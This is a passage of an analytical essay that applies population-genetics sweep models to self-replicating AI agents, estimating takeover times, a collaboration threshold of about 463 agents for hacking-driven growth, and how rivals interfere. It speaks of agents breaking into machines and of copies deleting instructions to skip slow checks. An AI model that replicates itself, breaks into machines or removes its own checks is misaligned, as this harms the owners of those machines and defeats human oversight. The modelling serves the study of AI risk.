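Some traits help only when two carriers meet. Suppose a variant can trade lists of vulnerable machines only with copies that use the same message format. If each agent meets one other agent at random per generation, and a carrier gains an edge of s only when it meets another copy of the variant, its average edge is s × p, where p is the variant's share of the population. With s = 0.1 and a share of one in 10,000, the average edge is about one in 100,000.

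Geneticists have studied the same situation in recessive gene variants, which have an effect only when inherited from both parents. Ewing and colleagues mention one that completely protects people from one form of malaria. It accounts for all or nearly all copies of the gene in most of sub-Saharan Africa but is very rare elsewhere.

For a recessive gene the smooth curve becomes dp/dt = s p²(1 − p). A sweep from one copy to all but one then takes about

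(1/s)(N + 2 ln N)

generations, or about 100,000 when N = 10,000 and s = 0.1. Nearly all of that time is the N/s that the variant spends crawling up from a single copy. But a real variant is not stuck with the average. Drift can carry a lucky line to a few hundred copies much faster than selection would, and only then does the edge take hold. Ewing and colleagues show that the average successful sweep takes about

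T ≈ 2.067 √(N/s) + 3 ln(Ns)/(2s)

generations, with N as the number of gene copies. (Their paper counts N organisms with two copies each and prints the first term with the same symbols, but the time unit in their equations implies that N in that term must be the number of copies.) The formula assumes the Wright-Fisher model. The 2.067 is 4/√π times Catalan's constant, 0.916.

With N = 10,000 and s = 0.1, the first term is 654 and the second is 104, for a total of about 757 generations. The variant is rare for about 690 of them, mostly at a share of around 3%, or 300 copies. If it had the full edge of 0.1 from the start, it would take over in only about 164 generations. Takeover times vary widely, with a standard deviation of about 250 generations.

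| N | Constant edge: generations | Edge needs a second copy: generations | Chance that a lone variant takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 118 | 276 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 164 | 757 | 0.36% |
| 1,000,000 | 256 | 6,709 | 0.036% |

The takeover time now grows with the square root of N, so counting the agents correctly matters much more than it does for an ordinary sweep. The variant's chance of taking over, 2√(s/(πN)), also falls as the population grows, while for a constant edge of 0.1 in the same model it stays at about 18%. In a population of 10,000, about 280 variants of this kind would have to arise, on average, before one took over.

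The square root disappears if the variant has even a modest edge while it is rare. Suppose the edge rises from 0.025 when the variant is rare to 0.075 when it is common. The leading terms that Ewing and colleagues give for genes of this kind add up to about 370 generations for 10,000 copies and 610 for a million. By the same method, a constant edge of 0.05 gives 276 generations for 10,000 copies, so the rising edge makes the takeover only about a third longer. *How long does it take to fix a favorable mutation* similarly finds that sweep times are "surprisingly insensitive" to how much a gene's effect depends on a second copy.

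Agents could get such a head start by launching their copies nearby. If a tenth of a variant's meetings are with its own relatives, its edge while rare is about 0.01 instead of nearly zero. The recessive formula therefore describes the extreme case, in which copies of the variant meet only by chance.

### When a population needs many agents to grow

Cooperation can also determine whether a whole population of agents grows or dies out. Crawley and Tanaka show this with what they call a toy theory in *Ecology of AI Agents* (preprint, October 2026). They count active AI systems that can help add more systems, so a controller and its helpers count as one agent if they act together.

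When agents work independently, each attempt to add agents succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ (kappa) agents on average, and a fraction μ (mu) of all agents disappears during each round of attempts. The population grows if κq is greater than μ, whatever its size, because gains and losses are both proportional to the number of agents.

When the agents collaborate, all N of them make one joint attempt, which succeeds with probability p(N) and adds κN agents. If each round lasts τ (tau), the average population changes according to

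τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ].

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat hacking a new machine as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of depth solves a fixed fraction of the remaining cases but multiplies the work, and more agents can do more work. The probability of failure then falls slowly as the population grows:

1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β),

where p₀ is the success rate of a group of N₀ agents and β, the collaboration gain, measures how much additional agents help. Growth begins when p(N) exceeds μ/κ. In the worked example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. Doubling the group then cuts the probability of failure by only 2.4%, but the gains add up, and the population grows once it has more than about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population that was dying out.

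The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of writing exploits for known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069. With the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls from about 1,800 agents to 88 across that range. They warn against extrapolating from three points, and the test did not measure whether agents could add more agents. The threshold is also sensitive to losses. If defenders removed a quarter more agents, so that growth required a success rate of 25% instead of 20%, it would rise from 463 to about 2,900. The theory assumes a constant loss rate, though Crawley and Tanaka note that larger populations might be easier to detect.

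There may be no threshold if extra agents soon stop helping. In a version of the model where a shared bottleneck limits useful work, the population in the example can't grow at any size unless β is above about 0.026. In a version where crowding eventually reduces the total work, it grows only between about 760 and 2,600 agents. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly on harder problems and may stop altogether, though he thinks more agents help to solve many problems faster. Crawley and Tanaka point to a study in which success on software reproduction tasks kept rising, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024 agents. Neither side has data on the case that matters here, agents that break into machines to add more agents.

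How collaboration affects a sweep depends on who shares its benefits. If every agent gains equally, the population grows faster or slower, but s between versions stays at zero. If only copies of the variant work together, the variant's own numbers must pass the threshold of 463. Suppose, for illustration, that each success doubles the group (κ = 1) and a fifth of the agents disappear per round. Sixteen collaborating variants would then shrink by about 10% per round on average, and a lone one by about 19%. A lone variant does worse here than in the recessive case, where it keeps pace with the resident, and drift is very unlikely to carry it to 463 copies. Someone could clear the threshold by launching 500 copies at once.

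The threshold describes the average, however, and in a model with joint attempts, chance can change a group's size by a large amount at once. A group of 300 has about a 19% chance of success in each round, and one success would take it to about 540 agents, well past the threshold.

### Copies that compete only nearby

A population is *well-mixed* if a new copy can land on any machine. Agents that scan the whole internet for targets might come close. Agents inside separate company networks or cloud accounts would compete mostly with their neighbors, and a variant that had taken over one network would still have to reach the next.

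Geneticists call such groups colonies. Greven, Pfaffelhuber and colleagues (2014), in *The fixation time of a strongly beneficial allele in a structured population*, calculated how long a sweep takes when a limited number of individuals move between them. For a large population, the average time in generations is about

(2 + (1 − γ)Δ) × ln(Ns)/s.

Here Δ (delta) is the number of moves needed to get from the variant's first colony to the most distant one, and γ (gamma) measures how much copies move between colonies. If a fraction m of copies moves to another colony in each generation, γ equals ln(Nm)/ln(Ns). When m is about equal to s, copies move as fast as selection acts, so γ is 1 and the colonies behave like one mixed population. When only about one copy in the whole population moves per generation, γ is 0 and each move adds half the time a normal sweep takes.

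Suppose two clusters hold 10,000 agents each, s is 0.1, and one copy in 1,000 moves to the other cluster per generation. With N = 20,000, γ is about 0.39, and the extra term adds 46 generations. In that time the variant's successful line grows to about 100 copies in the first cluster, enough to send a lasting migrant to the second cluster about once every ten generations. If the second cluster then takes 150 generations, as long as a normal sweep of 10,000 copies, the whole takeover takes 196 generations, compared with 164 if the 20,000 agents were mixed. The true time is probably a little shorter, since more migrants follow the first.

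A modest amount of movement removes most of the delay. In simulations of two colonies, *Adaptation in structured populations and fuzzy boundaries between hard and soft sweeps* finds that both complete their sweeps almost simultaneously when 20 or more gene copies move per generation. With less movement, the second colony lags behind.

Takeover is much slower along a long chain of clusters. If the variant arose at one end of a row of ten clusters of 10,000 agents, and copies could move only to the next cluster, takeover would take about 565 generations, including nine delays of 46 generations. A mixed population of 100,000 would need only 196. The 565 figure is probably too high, because the formula holds in the limit of very large populations and because later migrants speed up each new cluster's sweep.

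When movement is very rare, most of the takeover time is spent waiting for a migrant that founds a lasting line. Greven and colleagues treat this case separately, because the variant has almost filled its first colony before any such migrant leaves. If one copy moved between the two clusters every 100 generations, and each had a 9% chance of founding a lasting line, the second cluster would wait about 1,100 generations for its sweep to begin. In this case, s affects the total time mainly by changing how many migrants survive.

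Local competition slows a variant's takeover, sometimes enormously, but doesn't change its chance of eventually taking over, as long as movement leaves the sizes of the colonies unchanged. Under that condition, Greven and colleagues' formula for that chance depends only on the variant's share of the whole population. For example, suppose 1,000 agents form a ring and each can replace only its two neighbors. The variant can grow only at the two ends of its block, so if s is 0.1, it gains an average of 0.1 machines per generation. It still has a 9% chance of taking over, but the sweep lasts about 10,000 generations instead of 104.

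## What if the variant keeps arising, or rivals arise too?

Every takeover time so far starts when a variant appears and counts only the variants that survive. A population that doesn't contain the variant yet has to produce it first, and that wait can be much longer than the sweep. If each copy turns into the variant with probability u per generation, N copies produce Nu new variants per generation. Roughly a fraction s of them survive their early days, so lasting lines arrive at a rate of about N u s, and the average wait for the first one is

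1/(N u s) generations.

If N = 10,000, s = 0.1 and u is one in a million (an assumed value), a new variant appears every 100 generations and about one in ten survives, so the wait averages 1,000 generations. (The Moran model's exact survival probability, one in eleven, makes it 1,100.) The sweep then takes about 150 generations. With 33-hour generations, that is nearly four years of waiting and seven months of sweeping.

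The wait is also much harder to predict than the sweep. A tenth of waits end within 105 generations, and a tenth last more than 2,300, while the standard deviation of the sweep's length is only 18 generations.

A variant that keeps arising can take over a larger population sooner, whereas in the earlier case a larger population took longer. More copies make the sweep slightly longer but shorten the wait in proportion. The table uses u = one in a million and s = 0.1.

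| N | New variants per generation | Average wait | Sweep from a single copy | Wait and sweep together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 104 | 10,104 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 150 | 1,150 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 196 | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 242 | 242 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 1 | 288 | 260 |

The last column uses a formula from Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber (2008), *The pattern of genetic hitchhiking under recurrent mutation*, converted from the Wright-Fisher model to the Moran model. In the last three rows, the total is less than the wait plus the sweep because the variant keeps arising while the first lasting line grows, and the new arrivals add to the variant's numbers.

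Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber also worked out when *recurrent mutation*, in which the same variant arises repeatedly in different copies, changes how long the sweep takes. They timed the sweep from the last moment the variant was absent. When 2Nu is at most 1, the average length is the same as without recurrence, apart from small corrections. In their numerical analysis, new arrivals speed the variant up once it is fairly common, but they also allow slow lines to survive that would otherwise have died out, and the two effects cancel. When 2Nu exceeds 1, the variant never disappears again after its first appearance, and the sweep becomes shorter. In the Moran model the threshold is Nu = 1, as shown in the fourth row of the table.

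Pontz, Stana and Ram (2023), in *Fixation probability and fixation time under strong recurrent mutation*, checked these results against simulations. The classical formula, which ignores recurrence, worked well below the threshold but overestimated the time above it. Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber's formula worked in both cases, but did badly when the simulated sweep ended at 95% instead of 100%. The classical formula, recalculated for the 95% endpoint, was then the better of the two. The paper also gives a version that works for any starting or final share.

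### When many copies make the change in every generation

If Nu is well above 1, chance matters little at the start, and a smooth curve describes the whole rise to a majority. Each generation, a fraction u of the remaining residents turns into variants, which adds a term to the logistic equation:

dp/dt = s p(1 − p) + u(1 − p).

Borck (2010), in *The Effect of Recurrent Mutation on the Linkage Disequilibrium under a Selective Sweep*, uses the same equation as the large-population limit of a Moran model. To solve it, write the right-hand side as (1 − p)(sp + u). The quantity

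ln((sp + u)/(1 − p))

then rises in a straight line with slope s + u, just as the log-odds rose with slope s. It equals ln u when there are no variants and ln(s + 2u) when they make up half the population. Dividing the difference by the slope gives the time to a majority:

t = ln(2 + s/u)/(s + u).

With u = 0.001 and s = 0.1, this is ln 102/0.101, or about 46 generations. The formula doesn't contain N, so the time is the same for 10,000 copies as for a million. On the smooth curve, a variant that arose only once would need 92 generations in the smaller population and 138 in the larger.

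N has no effect because new variants make up the same share of the population, u, in the first generation whatever its size. Recurrence has nearly the same effect as starting the sweep at a share of u/s, here 1%. In the earlier table of milestones, a variant also took 46 generations to grow from 1% to half of the population.

| u | Generations to 50% | Generations to 99% | Population that produces ten new variants per generation |
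|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 69 | 115 | 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 46 | 91 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 23 | 64 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 9 | 38 | 200 |

Population size still affects how long the last resident survives. With u = 0.001 and 10,000 copies, the smooth curve takes about 137 generations to reach near-fixation, and 91 of those come after the variant gains a majority.

A trait can become common even if it doesn't affect replication. With s = 0, the formula gives ln 2/u, or 693 generations when u = 0.001. The trait's rising share would look like a slow sweep, though selection played no part.

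### Would copies of an AI agent keep making the same change?

In biology, u is usually tiny. Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber put the mutation rate of a single DNA base at about one in 100 million per generation. High rates mostly occur where many different mutations have the same effect, such as disabling a gene.

For AI agents, u could be far higher, but this is conjecture, since no published experiment has measured it. A thousand copies with the same weights, similar instructions and the same obstacle might well arrive at the same edit. Different edits would also count as the same variant if they changed replication equally. For example, an agent could skip a slow check by deleting an instruction, changing a setting or rewriting a script.

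However, language models usually choose their output with some randomness, and agents that have kept different notes may respond differently to the same problem. In the bacterial experiment described below, twelve populations started from the same ancestor in the same conditions, and the mutation the researchers tracked appeared in only one.

A laboratory could estimate u by running many copies in isolation and counting how many made the change. If 5 of 500 copies made it over ten generations, u would be about 0.001 per generation. A single event, such as a new defense that blocks their usual route, could also cause many copies to change at once. The variant would then start from a high share, and a constant u would describe it badly.

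Records of descent would show whether a variant had spread from one origin or many. In the Wright-Fisher model, according to Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber, two random carriers sampled after a sweep trace back to the same origin with probability of about 1/(1 + 2Nu). For 10,000 copies, that is 98% when u is one in a million and 5% when u is one in a thousand. Geneticists call a sweep with several origins a *soft sweep*. *The First Steps of Adaptation of Escherichia coli to the Gut Are Dominated by Soft Sweeps* reports such sweeps in living bacteria. Among agents, a soft sweep would preserve more of the population's other differences, because the descendants of each origin would carry its instructions and notes.

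### Losing the trait, and picking it up from others

Copies can also lose the trait. If each variant turns back into a resident with probability v per generation, and new variants no longer arise, the share follows

dp/dt = s p(1 − p) − v p,

and stops rising at p = 1 − v/s. With s = 0.1 and v = 0.01, the variant levels off at 90%. It still reaches half of a population of 10,000 in 104 generations, compared with 92 without such *reversion*, so early counts would give little hint of the ceiling.

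Hermisson and Pfaffelhuber leave out reversion because copies that revert replicate less well and so rarely leave descendants. That is reasonable for most purposes, but not for near-fixation. With v = 0.001, about 100 of 10,000 copies would still be residents however long the variant had been dominant. The last resident will usually disappear for long only when Nv/s is well below 1.

Exact copying of files should keep v low unless something restores the old version. If an operator reinstalled the original files on a random tenth of the machines every generation, for example, a variant with s = 0.1 would lose copies as fast as it gained them and could not spread.

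Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with errors and compete, provides some evidence. Programs in Avida earn large replication bonuses for performing logic operations. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* reports that none of these operations spread to the whole population under the default settings. At a rate of 0.85 mutations per program per generation, the operations that evolved ended at an average of 84.5% of the population. Lowering the rate to 0.5 raised the average to 90.0%. The paper attributes the incomplete spread to mutations that destroy the trait. The higher average at the lower mutation rate fits that explanation, but final shares varied a lot between runs.

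Live agents might also adopt the trait from one another without any copying. In the simplest model, a resident meets a random agent now and then and adopts the trait if that agent has it. If c is the rate of adoption when every agent met is a carrier, the equation becomes

dp/dt = (s + c) p(1 − p).

Adoption adds c to s. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.1, a sweep through 10,000 copies takes 92 generations on the smooth curve instead of 184. A trait that reduced replication could also spread this way if c were larger than the loss. Counts of the variant's share give only s + c, so separating the two requires records of which agents descended from which.

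If residents learn about a trick from a shared source, such as a message board like the one in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the rate at which they adopt it need not depend on how many others already use it. Adoption then acts like u. If a twentieth of the remaining residents adopted the trick in each generation, half the population would have it after 14 generations, even with no replication edge and whatever the population's size.

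### When rivals get in the way

While one favored variant is spreading, another may arise in a resident copy. Agents that copy themselves whole do not mix their traits, so the two lines compete (*clonal interference*), and at most one can take over.

Let U be the probability per copy and generation of any favorable change, and suppose for simplicity that all such changes give the same edge, s. Lasting rivals then arise at a rate of N U s. Most of those that interfere arise before the first variant has a majority, since later changes mostly occur in copies that already carry it, and those add to its advantage. The variant needs about (1/s) ln N generations to reach a majority, so the expected number of rivals in that time is

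N U s × (1/s) ln N = N U ln N.

Interference becomes common when this number is near 1. The edge cancels because a smaller edge makes the sweep longer but fewer rivals survive. With U at one in a million, the expected number is 0.09 for 10,000 copies and 14 for a million, and it passes 1 at about 88,000 copies. If one in a thousand copies gained a favorable change each generation, even a population of 1,000 would produce about seven lasting rivals per sweep. Conditions that make the variant recur often would therefore probably produce frequent rivals too. Pontz and colleagues give the same warning about their formulas, which follow a single variant.

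Suppose variant A, with s = 0.1, arises in a population of 10,000. After 40 generations, when A has about 55 copies, variant B, with s = 0.15, arises in a resident. On the smooth curve, A peaks at 57% around generation 106. At generation 120 the two variants are equally common and together make up 97% of the population. B reduces A to a single copy at generation 304. B takes 264 generations to go from its first copy to near-fixation, compared with 123 if A were absent, because it competes mostly with A, over which its advantage is only 0.05.

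A's growth over its first 40 generations would have pointed to a takeover by generation 184.

Philip Gerrish and Richard Lenski turned this idea into a theory in 1998. In their approximation, a variant that has survived its early days takes over unless a fitter one that also survives arises before it becomes dominant. If the expected number of such rivals is k, the chance that none arises is e^(−k). With N U ln N = 1 and half of the rivals fitter, k is 0.5 and the variant takes over 61% of the time.

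Hermann, González Casanova and colleagues (2024), in *From clonal interference to Poissonian interacting trajectories*, note that a later refinement of the theory by other researchers also counts fitter variants that arose earlier and are still growing. They study populations in which new favorable variants arise about once every ln N generations, and plot the logarithm of each variant's size against time. Each variant's line rises at a constant slope until one variant reaches the size of the whole population. The slope of every other line then drops by the slope the new dominant variant's line had, because the other variants must now compete with a fitter resident. Hermann and colleagues prove that a Moran model behaves this way in the limit of very large populations.

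When every favorable change gives the same edge c, as a ratio of offspring numbers, they also get an exact rate for the population's long-run gain in fitness. Per ln N generations, it is

λc²/(1 + c + λ), where λ = N U ln N.

Without interference, the gain would be λc²/(1 + c). With c = 0.1, the population keeps 92% of that gain when λ = 0.1, 52% when λ = 1 and 10% when λ = 10. More variants still speed up the gain, but it can't exceed c² per ln N generations. For 10,000 copies and c = 0.1, that ceiling is one step of 0.1 every 92 generations. The ceiling depends on the assumption that new variants arise only in the dominant line. If mutation is much faster, growing lines pick up further changes before they dominate, and the model no longer applies.

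### The evidence from bacteria

Lenski has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* growing in the same sugar-limited medium for tens of thousands of generations. In one of them, Stanek, Cooper and Lenski found a mutation that inserted a single DNA letter near two genes involved in building the cell wall (*Identification and dynamics of a beneficial mutation in a long-term evolution experiment*, 2009). They moved the mutation into the ancestor to test whether it was beneficial by itself, and it raised competitive fitness by about 5%. They then looked for it in frozen samples from earlier generations.

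| Generation | Bacteria tested | Carriers of the mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 51 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 14 (45%) |
| 1,500 | 30 | 29 (97%) |

The 5% is a ratio of growth rates. Since a generation in this experiment is one doubling, that ratio corresponds to s of about 0.035. With that advantage, the mutation should have gone from 45% to 97% in about 100 generations. By generation 1,500, fewer than one bacterium in ten million should have lacked it, but one of the 30 sampled did. Between the last two samples, its log-odds rose by only about 0.007 per generation, a fifth of the expected rate.

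Stanek and colleagues tested clonal interference directly by running 50 competitions between five carriers and five non-carriers from generation 1,000. The carriers were only 0.75% fitter on average, an s of about 0.005, which is close to the slope from the counts given the small samples. The non-carriers had evidently acquired favorable mutations of their own by then.

The experiment also shows why measuring a variant against its ancestor can be misleading. A faster-copying AI agent's advantage over the original version in a laboratory test might be much larger than its advantage over the agents it has to displace.

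Interference was just as prominent in three other experiments, where researchers sequenced whole populations as they evolved. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks Is the Major Adaptive Strategy in a Constant Environment* reports that 63% of the mutations identified fell back after reaching a peak, and 36% had died out by the end. These mutations had already become common enough to detect, so a variant can survive its early days, spread visibly and still lose.

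### Rivals that combine

Neither A nor B has to lose if a single copy can acquire both advantages. If B arises in a copy that already carries A, the advantages add up and A and B don't compete. But if B arises in a resident, the two must be combined later. Sexual species do this through recombination, which shuffles the parents' genes. Agents might do it by adopting each other's files, although no experiment has shown this.

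Yu, Etheridge and Cuthbertson (2008), in *Fixation Probability for Competing Selective Sweeps*, analyzed the case in which the second mutation is fitter than the first and arises early in its sweep. The chance that both take over depends mainly on the recombination rate multiplied by the population size. This chance can fall almost to zero when the product is small, but the two mutations barely affect each other when it is large. By the same logic, a rate of combination too low to matter among 1,000 agents could matter among a million.

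Stephan (2025), in *Fixation Time for Competing Beneficial Mutations and Their Genomic Footprint*, calculated how long a type carrying both mutations takes to take over. His main example has 20,000 copies, edges of 0.1 and 0.2, and a recombination rate of 0.005. On the logistic curve, a mutation with an edge of 0.1 takes 198 generations by itself. If the first mutation is at 0.7% when the second arises in a different copy, the combined type takes about 163 generations by his approximation. If the second arises in a copy that already carries the first, the combined type takes only about 100. The mutations interfere most when the first is still below 10% when the second appears.

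The combined type takes over faster than the single mutation only if recombination is frequent enough. In Stephan's example, the threshold is a recombination rate of about 0.00014 when the first mutation has a frequency of 0.7%, and it is lower when that mutation is more common. Below the threshold, the takeover lasts longer than 198 generations because of the wait for a copy with both advantages.
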